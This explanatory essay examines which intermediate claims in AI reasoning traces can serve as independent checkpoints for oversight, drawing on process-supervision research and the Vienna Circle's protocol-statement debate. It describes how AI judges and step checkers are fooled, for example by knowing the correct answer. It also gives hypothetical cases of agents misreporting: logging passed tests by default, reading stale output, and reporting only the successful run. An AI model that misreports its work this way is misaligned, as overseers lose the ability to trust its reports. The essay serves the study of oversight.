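# Which intermediate claims in AI reasoning can serve as independent checkpoints for oversight

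## What stepwise oversight asks of an intermediate claim

Process supervision trains and oversees AI systems by evaluating the steps of their reasoning as well as their final answers. It became practical because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, write out reasoning before they answer. This text is a reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, and it can run from a few lines of arithmetic to many pages. The statements in a trace that the conclusion depends on are its intermediate claims. Proofs and research reports also contain intermediate claims.

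Outcome supervision, which is older and simpler, rewards or judges a model by its final answer alone. Process supervision has a human expert or another model label each step correct or incorrect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contrasts the two with a legal compliance assistant that takes 12 steps to reach a regulatory verdict, where outcome supervision labels only the verdict and process supervision labels all 12 steps. A model trained to score steps in this way is called a process reward model. The early experiments, all in mathematics, favoured step labels, and the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the fact that step labels show where the reasoning went wrong. The survey also notes that step labels are expensive, and hard to define in fields where the correctness of a step is ambiguous.

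People who cannot judge an answer can often judge the steps towards it. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research group that built tools for reasoning with language models, gives the example of archaeologists dating the first stone tools. Nobody can look up the date, but a specialist can judge whether the tools came from a given layer of sediment, and whether the magnetic record in that layer's iron-bearing minerals fits the proposed age. Ought wanted AI to work like this because the outcome of a thirty-year forecast or a policy decision arrives too late to train on, and because a system rewarded for outcomes has an incentive to game whatever measures them.

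The proposal depends on dividing the task into pieces that are meaningful on their own, and training can make them lose that meaning. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program with a component that looks like a model of the world. Because training tunes all the components together to predict reward, that component need not represent anything a person could check. Written reasoning can have a similar problem. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on final answers alone, in chess and school mathematics. The answers improved, but the claims in the reasoning traces became less accurate and less consistent.

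Overseers already rely on reasoning traces. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that it is typical to have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that traces will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. So it matters which claims an overseer could still check if the trace as a whole deserved little trust.

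### Three conditions

An independent checkpoint is an intermediate claim that meets three conditions:

1. The overseer can settle the claim without assuming the conclusion.
2. The overseer has something to go on besides the model's word.
3. A failed check would change the verdict on the conclusion.

Suppose a model reviews the medical literature and concludes that iron supplements would help a certain patient. One of its claims is that a particular trial assigned its patients at random. This claim is an independent checkpoint because the overseer can check it in the trial's paper, without relying on the model's word or deciding whether iron works, and because the conclusion loses some of its support if the claim is false. The model also claims that two unfavourable trials were badly run. That claim is a checkpoint too if the trials' papers describe a broken protocol. If the only sign of bad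 conduct is that the results were unfavourable, the overseer would already have to believe that the supplements work to accept the claim, so it cannot serve as an independent checkpoint.

A judge can depend on the model it is assessing even when it runs its own checks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) categorizes the reasoning of AI judges that assess another model's work. One category is "frame inheritance", in which the judge accepts the other model's rule or way of dividing up the problem, then checks against that instead of the problem statement. In coding tasks, this often meant that the judge ran real code, but only on test cases that had already appeared in the debate, so an interested party had chosen the inputs. Between 35% and 70% of wrongful approvals in these tasks showed the pattern, depending on which models took part.

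The requirement that a claim bear on the conclusion is easy to overlook, because a step can be correct without helping to reach the conclusion. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines a step checker as a function that returns yes if the latest step validly follows from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those earlier steps are correct. This local check settles a single claim without re-examining the whole argument. Assuming the earlier steps are correct is harmless because it doesn't assume what the latest step is supposed to prove. But the definition does not require a trace to make progress towards an answer, as the paper points out. A model could therefore pass every check by writing true statements that don't lead to an answer.

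### The conditions in probabilities

Two of the conditions have a compact statement. Write S for the claim, C for the conclusion, and "pass" for the event that the check passes. Settling the claim without assuming the conclusion means that

P(pass | S, C) = P(pass | S, not C)

P(pass | not S, C) = P(pass | not S, not C)

In words: given whether the claim is true, the chance that the check passes does not depend on whether the conclusion is true. The claim bears on the conclusion if

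P(S | C) > P(S | not C)

so that the claim is more probable if the conclusion is true than if it is false. This asks for much less than proof. The conclusion may survive the claim's failure, but it has to become less probable.

Both statements come from the philosophy of science. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models a scientist who tests a hypothesis through one of its consequences, using an instrument that may be broken. A working instrument always reports correctly, while a broken one gives a positive report with some fixed probability, regardless of the facts. A checker who accepts everything the AI model says behaves like the broken instrument, with that probability close to 1. Having something else to go on therefore means having a reason, from outside the AI model, to think that true claims pass more often than false ones.

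In their numerical example, the hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, the instrument is as likely to be working as broken, and a broken instrument gives a positive report half the time. The consequence has probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. One positive report then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 1/2 to 5/8. An instrument known to be perfect would raise it only to 3/4, because the consequence is only moderate evidence for the hypothesis, so better checking cannot make up for a claim that is only weak evidence for the conclusion.

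One might expect support to travel along the chain automatically, from check to claim and from claim to conclusion. It doesn't. Roche (2012), in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, gives a counterexample with playing cards. Learning that a card is a heart supports the claim that it is red, and its being red supports the conclusion that it is a diamond, yet a heart is certainly not a diamond. Tomoji Shogenji had proved in 2003 that support does pass along when the middle claim "screens off" the evidence, meaning that once the truth or falsity of the claim is known, the evidence says nothing further about the conclusion. This is the independence requirement again, read from the other end. Where it holds, Shogenji's argument, which Roche sets out, gives the size of the effect:

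P(C | pass) − P(C) = [P(S | pass) − P(S)] × [P(C | S) − P(C)] / [1 − P(S)]

The first bracket measures how strongly the check bears on the claim, and the second measures how strongly the claim bears on the conclusion. If either is zero, the check does not change the probability of the conclusion. In the instrument example, both brackets are 1/4 and the divisor is 1/2, so the probability rises by 1/8.

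### The checker who knows the answer

Independence is the requirement that ordinary practice breaks most easily. Suppose, as an invented example, that a set of solutions all reach the right answer and that each step in them has a 0.8 probability of being sound. A blind checker, who doesn't know whether the answer is right, passes 95% of sound steps and 10% of faulty ones. Of every 100 steps, it passes 76 sound ones and 2 faulty ones, so a pass raises the probability that a step is sound to 76/78, or 0.974. An informed checker still passes 95% of sound steps, but knowing that the answer is right leads it to pass half of the faulty ones. It therefore passes 76 sound steps and 10 faulty ones, and a pass raises the probability only to 76/86, or 0.884. About one in nine of the steps it approves is faulty, compared with one in 39 for the blind checker.

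Even the 10% figure is optimistic for current technology. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking steps in very hard mathematics, found that checkers marked the vast majority of steps correct, including the faulty ones. One checker accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only a single input.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, measured how much a correct answer sways models when they grade a solution. They took mathematics problems with correct worked solutions and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the answer, by deleting a necessary step, shuffling the order of the steps, removing a premise from the question, or replacing the derivation with circular reasoning. Nine reasoning models graded the 1,001 results. The share of flawed solutions that got full marks ranged from 16.6% for the best model to 74.8% for the worst. When both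 the reasoning and the answer were wrong, no model gave full marks more than 2.6% of the time.

Part of that gap probably comes from the kinds of flaw involved, since the solutions with wrong answers contained different mistakes, and a deleted step is harder to spot than an arithmetic error. The 195 people who took the same test were close to chance on deletions. Overall, though, they graded 74.5% of the spoiled solutions correctly, not far below the 80.8% of problems they could solve. By contrast, all nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems.

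Sun and colleagues ran a further experiment to test the cause in four models with public weights. They took flawed solutions that the model had approved and replaced its internal representation of the right answer with that of an answer one too high. This flipped between 52% and 86% of the verdicts. The flips alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model should reject a solution whose answer it takes to be wrong. The stronger evidence is that the models' written responses then excused bad steps much less often and began to object to them, according to an AI annotator whose labels agreed with human labels 74% of the time.

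Hiding the answer from the checker is only a partial remedy, because the models in the study often solved the problem first and then looked for a match. Process reward models, which are trained specifically to score steps, failed in a similar way. One caught 93.8% of bad solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training labels are responsible. A common automatic method scores a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the correct answer, so a bad step can score well if a strong model recovers from it.

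*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a checker only for judging final answers correctly, and the checker also gets better at checking steps. That makes sense where bad steps lead to wrong answers, but the reward doesn't train the checker to reject a bad step that leads to a correct answer.

An informed checker's pass is still some evidence for the answer. Roche's theorem shows that support for a claim carries over to the conclusion even when the evidence favours the conclusion beyond what the claim contributes. That condition holds here, because a checker that can solve the problem has more or less confirmed the answer, though its pass is little evidence about the step. On problems hard enough to need stepwise oversight, the checker cannot solve the problem, so its opinion of the answer is a guess or a copy of the model's, and its pass is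 only weak evidence for the answer.

### The same demand in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science faced this problem because they wanted observations that could test a theory without presupposing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) describes how many logical empiricists of the early twentieth century hoped to keep observation separate from theory and use it as a pure basis for judging theories. The Vienna Circle intended protocol statements to be the basic records of such observations. The standard objection is that observations are theory-laden. Even a thermometer reading is evidence about a fever only if certain claims about thermometers are true.

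Scientists have nonetheless found ways to check an observation without relying on the conclusion it supports. Hans Pettersson's assistants reported faint flashes on a screen, which they took as signs that certain elements were disintegrating, while Ernest Rutherford's laboratory saw none. James Chadwick visited and had the assistants watch the screen while he secretly switched the equipment between its normal setting and one in which no particles could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both, so Chadwick could tell that their counts were unreliable without knowing which elements disintegrate. In 1912, by contrast, Robert Millikan accepted an observation, then rejected it when he saw what it implied. He marked the data from one oil drop "Publish", calculated the electron's charge from it, found the value out of line with his others, and wrote "Won't work".

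Chadwick's method works when the reasons for trusting a check are unrelated to the theory being tested. Often they are related, as when the theory of the instrument and the hypothesis belong to one larger theory. Bovens and Hartmann show that such a connection can help as well as harm. Suppose the instrument's theory has probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, and a broken instrument reports positively a third of the time. In their model, a positive report raises the probability of a hypothesis that started at 0.1 to about 0.27, while an equally trustworthy but unconnected instrument would raise it only to 0.19. If the hypothesis started at 0.9, the connected instrument raises it to 0.967 and the unconnected one to 0.988, so the connected instrument leaves almost three times as much doubt. The conclusions of a capable model mostly resemble this second case, because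 they are probably right and the overseer is trying to rule out the exceptions.

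## The Vienna Circle's dispute over protocol statements, and Quine's reply

The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna from 1924 to 1936 under the philosopher Moritz Schlick. Its members all wanted scientific claims to be tested against observation, but between 1932 and 1934 they argued in print about what form a record of an observation takes, whether it can be wrong, and what justifies relying on it.

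### Records that can be wrong

Rudolf Carnap, a logician in the Circle, at first took the traditional view. According to *Conceptions of Protocol Sentences in Neurath and Carnap and the Bipartite Metatheory Conception* (Bentley, 2024), he held in early 1932 that a protocol statement directly records a scientist's experience and that nobody can reject it, because knowledge starts there. The view is appealing because testing has to stop somewhere, and it can stop at a record that needs no test.

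Otto Neurath, a social scientist, attacked this view the same year in *Protocol Sentences* (1932). He imagines a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand, Kalon writes that at 3:16 he saw nothing in the room except a table, and with his right, that at 3:16 he saw nothing in it except a bird. Both are protocol statements, and science cannot keep both. Somebody has to discard at least one, perhaps without being able to tell which. Neurath thought the same applies when a protocol statement conflicts with a whole body of laws and other records, although exposing that contradiction takes a longer argument. He concluded that scientists may discard any statement, including protocol statements. He compared them to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea and can never take it into dry dock.

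Neurath also denied that people have special authority over their own records. In his example, when Robinson Crusoe reads the notes he made yesterday, he has the same relation to their writer as he has to Friday. Neurath added the case of a man who has lost his memory and sight and reads his old notes with a special apparatus, as if a stranger had written them. An AI agent that resumes a long task from notes it left in a file is in much the same position.

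As Ambrus (2024) points out in *Sources of Linguistic Physicalism*, the argument works only if people cannot reliably recognise an experience as the same kind they had before. Carnap probably did not share this assumption. If people can recognise experiences in this way, yesterday's Crusoe has a link to today's Crusoe that Friday lacks. But this link would help only Crusoe, because anyone else checking his notes would still have to treat them as a stranger's.

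Neurath compared checking records to running them through a sorting machine whose gears are the accepted laws and records. A bell rings when somebody feeds in a protocol statement that contradicts them. The operator must then either replace the statement or rebuild the machine, and the bell doesn't show which to do.

### Carnap's two languages and Popper's jury

In *On Protocol Sentences*, Carnap (1932) gave up the idea that protocol statements cannot be revised. He now thought their form was a matter of choosing a convenient language, and he described two such languages.

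In the first language, protocol statements are raw signals that somebody has to translate. Carnap's example is a machine that displays numbered disks. Observers find that it displays 1 and 4 in light rain, 1 and 5 in heavy rain, and 3 and 4 in light hail. They compile a dictionary from such cases, which lets them read 3 and 5 as heavy hail even though they have never seen that combination. The same method works for a person who speaks an unknown language. If a translation turns out to be false, the observers can correct the dictionary without changing the signal.

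Carnap noticed that the same signal can be translated as "it is raining" or as "the speaker is in the state that rain normally produces." The second translation is safer because it stays true even if a recording of rain has fooled the speaker, but people usually want to know about the weather. An overseer can also read an AI agent's message in both ways. "The tests passed" may be evidence about the tests, or only evidence that the agent is in whatever state leads it to write those words. To draw a conclusion about the tests, the overseer has to infer a probable cause from its effect, and needs to know how often such messages have been right before.

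In the second language, protocol statements are ordinary statements of science and need no translation. Carnap credited this idea to Neurath but preferred a more radical version he had learned from Karl Popper, a philosopher outside the Circle. In Popper's version, any statement about a particular thing at a particular place and time can serve as a protocol statement, and any such statement can be tested further.

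Carnap illustrated this with a pendulum. The law

T = 2π√(l/g)

gives the time T that a pendulum takes for one full swing, from its length l and the strength of gravity g. With a length of 245.3 cm and g at 981 cm/s², T should be 3.14 seconds. An experimenter watches 20 swings, which begin at 5:37:04 and end at 5:38:07. That makes 63 seconds, or 3.15 seconds a swing, which is close enough to support the law. Somebody who doubts the clock reading can look into the clock's calibration or bring in a second observer. A physiologist could even confirm that the experimenter had no fever and had taken no drugs. Each of these checks produces new records, and a determined sceptic could test those as well.

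So checking ends when the people doing it decide that it has gone far enough. Popper made this part of his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. His "basic statements" assert that there is a certain thing at a certain place and time. Each must be about a single case, so that it can contradict a universal law, and other people must be able to test it. Researchers accept basic statements by agreement. Popper wrote that experience may move them to accept a statement but cannot justify it, any more than "thumping the table" could, because only a statement can justify a statement. He compared the agreement to a jury's verdict, which settles what happened for the purposes of the case, though a later court can overturn it.

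The jury comparison also exposes a weakness in Popper's view. A jury's verdict deserves respect because the jurors heard witnesses and followed rules of evidence. If experience never justifies a basic statement, it is hard to see why agreement among people who looked should count for more than agreement among people who did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* notes that to explain why accepting basic statements is rational, Popper would have had to bring in the psychology of perception, which he wanted to keep out.

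### Schlick's moments of certainty

Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, objects that his colleagues' account leaves knowledge with no connection to reality. He argues that if every statement is open to revision, and truth is only agreement among statements, then a careful fairy tale is as true as a chemistry textbook. The storyteller can remove every contradiction from the tale. If it conflicts with what other people have observed, the storyteller can demand that they revise their observations.

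This objection has more force now than in 1934. A language model can easily write pages of reasoning in which all the figures agree, so the internal consistency of a reasoning trace is weak evidence that its claims are true.

Schlick looked for the missing contact in what he called confirmations, such as "Here now blue". Words like "here" and "now" get their meaning from an act of pointing, so a person can understand the statement only by attending to the blue, which also shows them that it is true. Schlick therefore believed a confirmation could not be mistaken. But its certainty lasts only as long as the experience. If he writes down that M. S. perceived blue on a certain day in April 1934, that is a different statement, which can be false because he may have misremembered or made a slip in writing.

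In Schlick's account, confirmations come at the end of a test. An astronomer predicts that a star will line up with the cross-wires of a telescope at a certain time, then looks and sees that it does. At that moment, the question is settled for the astronomer. Nobody else can share the moment, and a minute later the astronomer has only a memory or a note. Schlick accepted this and said that nobody could build on confirmations because they are gone as soon as one starts to build. An overseer needs a checkpoint they can store, pass on and return to when a doubt comes up, so a confirmation cannot serve as one.

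Schlick also argued, more helpfully, that how far people should trust a statement depends on where it came from. People believe a widely reported fact of geography without checking it themselves because they know how such reports come about and trust the process. The wide agreement is a result of that trust. On this point Schlick was closer to Neurath than either of them suggested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* (2006) notes that even Schlick granted that all scientific statements are fallible, and Neurath wanted every protocol statement to include its origin.

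### Otto's table and an agent's test log

Neurath's standard example of a protocol statement concerns a man called Otto. Shortened a little, it has this form:

Otto's protocol, 3:17: [Otto to himself, 3:16: (a table in the room at 3:15, perceived by Otto)]

Neurath required a complete protocol statement to name an observer, so he ruled out "Now red circle", which is very close to what Schlick would later call a confirmation. In 1935 Neurath separated the act of seeing from the thing seen, which gave the protocol statement four layers. Uebel, in *Neurath's Protocol Statements* (1993), reads each layer as a different condition for accepting the innermost statement as a scientific datum. *Neurath's protocol statements revisited* (2009) treats the form as the beginnings of a theory of testimony, or when to believe what other people report.

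The outermost layer requires that Otto made this report at 3:17. The next requires that he believed what he reported. Neurath included it because people lie and joke. Otto might say to himself that he saw a bird and then write "table" to amuse himself. The third layer requires that Otto perceived the table rather than repeating a rumour, and the innermost requires that there was a table. Somebody who accepts every layer except the innermost thinks Otto was sincere but deceived, perhaps by a hallucination. If they accept only the outermost, they may think he lied. Bentley reports that in 1941 Neurath drew up charts to record which parts of a report about a zebra an evaluator accepts.

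The same form fits an AI agent's log. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent called A repairs a program and then logs the sentence "All 212 tests passed." Written out in Neurath's way, the entry becomes:

A's log, 14:07: [A's reasoning trace, 14:06: (output received by A, 14:05: (all 212 tests passed on the repaired code))]

| Layer | Otto's report | The agent's log | How this layer alone can fail |
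| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record | Otto made the report at 3:17 | A made the entry at 14:07 | Another agent made the entry under A's name |
| Formulation | Otto told himself at 3:16 that there was a table | A's trace at 14:06 states that the tests passed | A ignored the output and logged a pass by default |
| Perception | Otto saw the table | A received the output of this test run | A read saved output from an earlier run |
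| Fact | There was a table in the room at 3:15 | All 212 tests passed on the repaired code | The test command ran on an old copy of the code |

In the first three failures, the tests may well have passed on the repaired code, so an overseer who reran them would find nothing wrong. These failures still matter because an agent that logs a pass by default will also log one when the tests fail.

Each layer has its own check. Access records can establish who wrote the entry. The overseer can compare the trace with the log, but the model wrote both, so a match between them is weaker evidence than a match with something the model did not write. A copy of the terminal output that the agent cannot edit shows what it received, and a fresh run of the tests shows whether they pass. The overseer can skip the outer layers when a fresh run is possible, but needs them when nobody can repeat the event, such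 as when the agent reports what a web page displayed an hour ago. *Protocol statements, physicalism, and metadata* (2022) makes a related point about science, arguing that Neurath anticipated today's interest in metadata, the information about how, when and where somebody collected the data.

Neurath's contemporaries mostly disliked the form. Carnap doubted that it was practical and thought it was logically defective because a statement about another statement contained that statement as a clause. Bertrand Russell complained that it based all empirical knowledge on people's recollections of words they had used earlier. Bentley answers that Russell read the brackets as ordinary grammar, when Neurath used them to set out the conditions for accepting a report. Scholars still disagree about the details, and Nottelmann (2006), in *Otto Neurath on the Structure of Protocol Sentences*, finds problems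 in Uebel's reading. The log example doesn't depend on who is right, because a table with one row per condition serves the same purpose as the brackets.

### Quine's observation sentences

Neurath's layers help to locate an error in a report, but they don't specify what kind of statement belongs at the centre. "There was a table in the room" is a good candidate, but "the economy was in recession" is not, even if Otto sincerely reports it. By 1936 Carnap was recommending that such statements use terms that a person can apply or withhold after a few observations. Willard Van Orman Quine, an American philosopher who visited Carnap's circle in 1932–33 and became its most important critic, spent much of his career trying to define these statements exactly.

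Quine held that most sentences can be tested against experience only together with many others. Observation sentences are the exception, and he defined them by how people respond to them, without mentioning private experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes two criteria. The individual criterion is that whether a person would assent to the sentence depends only on what is stimulating their senses at the time. "It's warm in here" passes. "There's milk in the refrigerator" fails unless the person is looking into the refrigerator, because otherwise assent depends on memory.

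The exact same pattern of nerve firings rarely recurs, so Quine needed to sort patterns into types. He couldn't rely on physical resemblance, because a driver approaching a red light receives almost the same stimulation as a driver approaching a green one but responds quite differently. Quine therefore counted two patterns as similar, roughly, if they tend to lead to the same response.

The social criterion is that the individual criterion holds throughout the community. In 1960 Quine took this to mean that any two people who receive the same stimulation will give the same verdict. He soon saw that this could not be right, because people have different nerves and so cannot receive the same stimulation. He worked on the problem intermittently for 35 years and eventually solved it by comparing occasions instead of stimulations. On this version, a sentence qualifies if an occasion that disposes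 one speaker to assent also disposes the others to assent.

For this to work, occasions that seem alike to one person must usually seem alike to another. Quine thought that natural selection had made people's standards of similarity agree. That explanation does not cover a human overseer and an AI model. If the two are to share basic records, somebody has to test whether they sort cases alike.

Observation sentences offer some of what Schlick wanted, because they are tied directly to the senses, and unlike confirmations they are available to every witness. They are not certain, though. Suppose somebody has put a lifelike fake rabbit in a field. Most witnesses will assent to "There's a rabbit", but a witness who knows about the trick will not, although the same light reaches everyone's eyes. Assent therefore depends partly on background knowledge even in the simplest cases. Norwood Hanson,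 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend thought this dependence went much deeper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that Quine never fully appreciated the point, but that his account survives it. For some sentences, people's senses dispose them to assent almost only when the sentence is true, so being an observation sentence becomes a matter of degree.

Background knowledge improves the verdict in this example, unlike the knowledge of the right answer that swayed the AI graders. The witness knows what produced the appearance of a rabbit, which is relevant to whether there is one. An overseer who hides the conclusion from checkers should therefore still tell them as much as possible about how a record was produced.

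Theories imply little about single occasions, so Quine linked them to observation sentences through observation categoricals. These have the form "Whenever this happens, that happens", with an observation sentence in each place. His stock example is "Whenever there's smoke, there's fire." An observation sentence is true on some occasions and false on others, but a categorical is true or false once and for all, so a theory can imply it. To test the theory, someone finds or creates an occasion on which the first part holds and checks whether the second part does. Carnap's pendulum example yields roughly this kind of categorical, "Whenever this pendulum completes 20 swings, the second hand advances by about 63 seconds." A single clear failure refutes the categorical but doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is wrong.

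In Quine's final version, people agree about occasions, but each person's understanding of an observation sentence is still tied to that person's own nerves. The same is true of every categorical built from such sentences, so strictly speaking two scientists never have the same evidence. The philosopher Gary Kemp has recently proposed a repair that moves the stimulus outside the body. He ties each observation sentence to a "stimulus field", the light, sound and other physical conditions in a thin region around the observer, perhaps a centimetre deep, over a few seconds. The field for "Rabbit!" is the range of conditions that prompts assent in, say, at least 95% of a sample of speakers. Because these conditions are physical facts outside anyone's nervous system, two people can be in the same ones.

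Kemp also brings back dated records, which Quine had considered and dropped, such as the statement that if it was raining at a given latitude and longitude at five in the morning on 9 March 1981, there were clouds. Somebody who was there can affirm this, a second person can accept it from the first, and a third from the second. A chemist can likewise have evidence from experiments she never saw. Kemp leaves open how reliable a statement remains as it passes along such a chain, which is the problem Neurath's layers address. Stimulus fields also don't distinguish the fake rabbit from a real one, since a good enough fake sends the same light to the eye.

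### Usable records without certainty

Certainty is the only property in this dispute that a basic record doesn't need. Schlick could keep it only for experiences that nobody can store, while Carnap's pendulum test works even with a clock that might be wrong. The test needs a record that other people can examine, easily agree about, and trace to its origin if they disagree.

A record can have some of these properties and lack the others. If a model writes in its trace that a proof "looks nearly complete", anyone can read the remark, but two readers have no easy way to agree on whether it is true. Everyone will agree on what an unlabelled screenshot of a test result displays, but nobody can find out which program produced it. Test output does better on both counts if it is stored with the time and the version of the code on a system the agent cannot alter. It can still mislead, because the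 storage system may be faulty or the command may have tested the wrong files, but an overseer who suspects this can check the system's records and run the command again.

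## Priestley and Lavoisier's gas test

In the 1770s, the English chemist Joseph Priestley used a test to compare samples of gas. He filled a graduated tube with water, stood it upside down in a water bath, ran the gas in and noted the water level. Then he added "nitrous air", which chemists now call nitric oxide, and read the level again. Nitric oxide combines with oxygen, and the product dissolves in water, so the more oxygen a sample contains, the higher the water rises.

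Priestley thought that burning and breathing release a substance called phlogiston, and he did not believe in oxygen. He took the change in level to measure how much phlogiston the gas already contained, so a large rise meant little phlogiston. He taught the test to the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who later gave up phlogiston and took the same change to measure free oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lavoisier still reported the same water levels as Priestley. The two also gave similar figures for how long mice survived and candles burned in closed jars.

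An overseer who distrusts an AI model's conclusion needs this kind of record. The overseer can use the water levels without accepting the model's theory, but has to accept that theory to use the result if the model gives only the phlogiston content.

Priestley's theory could have spoiled the agreement in three ways. It might have changed what he saw in the tube, or what he meant by the words in his report. Or he might have had to assume the theory to get any result, in which case the result could hardly count against it.

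### What the two chemists saw

Norwood Hanson made the term "theory-laden" famous in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), although Gilbert Ryle had used it earlier, as Votsis points out in *Perception and observation unladened* (2014). Hanson argued that Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler would, in an important sense, not see the same thing at dawn, because Brahe thought that the sun moved round a fixed earth and Kepler thought that the earth turned. He also thought it "too easy" to say that Priestley and Lavoisier made the same observations but used them differently, because that would not explain why scientists disagree.

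Thomas Kuhn supported a similar view by citing an experiment in which people glimpsed playing cards of the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. They at first reported ordinary cards, and described the odd ones correctly only after repeated exposures. Kuhn inferred that scientists with different theories may have different visual experiences of the same scene. But since people eventually identified the cards correctly, their expectations only delayed them.

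In *small-e empiricism* (2026), the philosopher John Norton replies that Hanson conflates two senses of "see". Two people can have the same view of a house even if only one of them recognises it as a childhood home. Tycho and Kepler likewise have the same view of the sun but understand it differently, and further evidence can settle which understanding is correct.

Fodor's *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) gives a more detailed answer, based on the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads that bend inwards and the other has arrowheads that bend outwards. On the usual explanation, the visual system treats the figures as corners of solid objects, one nearer than the other, and corrects for the distance. So perception does involve inference from background assumptions, as Hanson and Kuhn thought. Yet a person who has measured the lines and knows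 they are equal still sees one as longer, because that knowledge doesn't reach the visual system.

Fodor concludes that perception draws on some of a person's beliefs but is insulated from much of the rest. Hanson and Kuhn need the stronger premise that it can draw on all of them, including theories of combustion. Fodor also thinks Hanson should have tried to explain why scientists agree so often, rather than why they disagree, because evidence always leaves several theories open and disagreement is to be expected. Part of Fodor's explanation is that people can see an unwelcome result even when they like the theory it contradicts.

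This insulation covers only how things look. Fodor accepts that people use everything they know when they decide what to believe, which is why nobody familiar with the illusion believes the lines differ. Observers write their reports after deciding what to believe, so theory can still distort those reports. Votsis asks what good it would do to protect the early stages of perception if the later stages were heavily distorted.

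Arthur Worthington's studies of splashing drops show how a belief can affect which observations a scientist takes seriously. From 1875 he drew the splashes he saw by the light of a flash, and he drew them as symmetrical. When he began to photograph them in 1894, the splashes turned out to be irregular. He went back to his old drawings and found that he had recorded some irregular splashes but had dismissed them as accidents because he believed in an ideal splash.

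Fodor's argument is about human senses, and there is no reason to assume a similar barrier in a language model, which may read a step and the conclusion in the same text. The experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that the barrier is weak or absent, since models accepted fewer bad steps after the researchers altered the models' internal representation of the answer.

### What their words meant

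Two observers can see the same thing and still fail to agree on a report because they use the same words differently. For example, someone who thinks heat is a fluid and someone who thinks it is the motion of particles may both write "temperature" and mean different things.

Paul Feyerabend drew the most radical conclusion from this. He held that an observation sentence has no meaning until somebody connects it with a theory, and that its meaning changes with the theory. Sufficiently different theories would then share no observation statements, and in his words, "each theory will possess its own experience". No experiment could decide between them, because the two sides would have no common statement of its outcome. Kuhn took the milder view that supporters of rival theories can communicate only partially, because they have no neutral language in which to state both theories or even their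 consequences.

Lavoisier could not accept "The gas contains little phlogiston" in any sense that Priestley intended, which makes it a good example for Feyerabend. But Priestley could also report that the water had risen by a certain number of marks, and Lavoisier could accept that. Most reports have a similarly cautious alternative. A doctor examining a feverish patient can report measles, symptoms of measles or red spots. The more cautious descriptions give less information about the illness, but a colleague who doubts the diagnosis can still accept them.

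In an earlier draft, *The Terminal Obsession* (2025), Norton agrees with Kuhn that nobody is likely to devise a language that describes experience and assumes nothing beyond it. He thinks science can do without one. To compare two theories, scientists need only a description that is neutral between those two, even if it assumes a lot of other theory. For instance, neuroscientists who disputed whether nerve impulses consist of electrical currents could all measure the same voltages and agree on what "voltage" meant. This requirement is weaker than Quine's, because a whole community had to agree on his observation sentences.

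### Assuming the theory under test

The remaining worry is circularity. If researchers use a theory to produce the evidence for it, the evidence may be bound to agree.

Peter Kosso argues in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Observation* (1998) that even if every observation depends on some theory, it need not depend on the theory it tests. An astronomer testing a theory of planetary motion relies on optics, not on that theory, to trust the telescope, so the test isn't circular.

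Ian Hacking's argument, summarised by Votsis, gives researchers a way to test whether the background theories are causing errors. If optical and electron microscopes, which work on different principles, reveal the same structure in a cell, it would be a strange accident for unrelated errors to have produced the same picture. The argument is weaker when the errors could have a common source. Two AI checkers trained on much the same text, for example, may agree because they learned the same mistake.

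Allan Franklin and his co-authors argued in 1989 that even Kosso's independence is not strictly necessary. Votsis illustrates the point with quasars, very bright and distant objects whose sideways speeds astronomers calculate using special relativity. The theory says such objects cannot travel faster than light, but the calculation could still give a speed above that limit, which would count against the theory. A speed below the limit is weaker evidence in the theory's favour, because if relativity were false, the calculated speeds would be wrong in some unknown way and might still fall below the limit.

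James Woodward makes a similar point about Robert Millikan's measurements of the electron's charge. Millikan assumed that charge comes in equal units, and that assumption shaped both his design and the way he described his results. But his oil drops could have given values with no common unit, so the assumption didn't guarantee results that confirmed it. By contrast, Elizabeth Anderson shows how a study can rule out contrary evidence in advance. In her example, researchers assume that divorce is bad for families and therefore ask people only about its harms, so the answers can't show whether any respondents are better off.

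Woodward's defence covers the experiment but not everything Millikan did with the results. When he dropped a reading because its value looked wrong, he published neither the reading nor a reason for leaving it out. An experiment can't refute a theory if the experimenter discards the results that contradict it. The same problem arises when an AI agent runs an analysis ten times and reports only the run that worked.

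### Winding back

Priestley's statement about phlogiston fails Kosso's condition, but his water levels meet it. Norton calls the move from the first to the second "winding back". He treats an observation as a physical process that runs from the thing under study to a record, whereas people reason in the opposite direction. Winding back means moving the description closer to the record until it no longer uses the disputed theory.

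The procedure has five steps:

1. Write out the claims that lead from the record to the result.
2. Name the assumption behind each inference.
3. Mark the assumptions that are in dispute.
4. Go back towards the record until you reach a claim that needs none of the marked assumptions.
5. Reason forward again from that claim under each rival theory, and compare the results.

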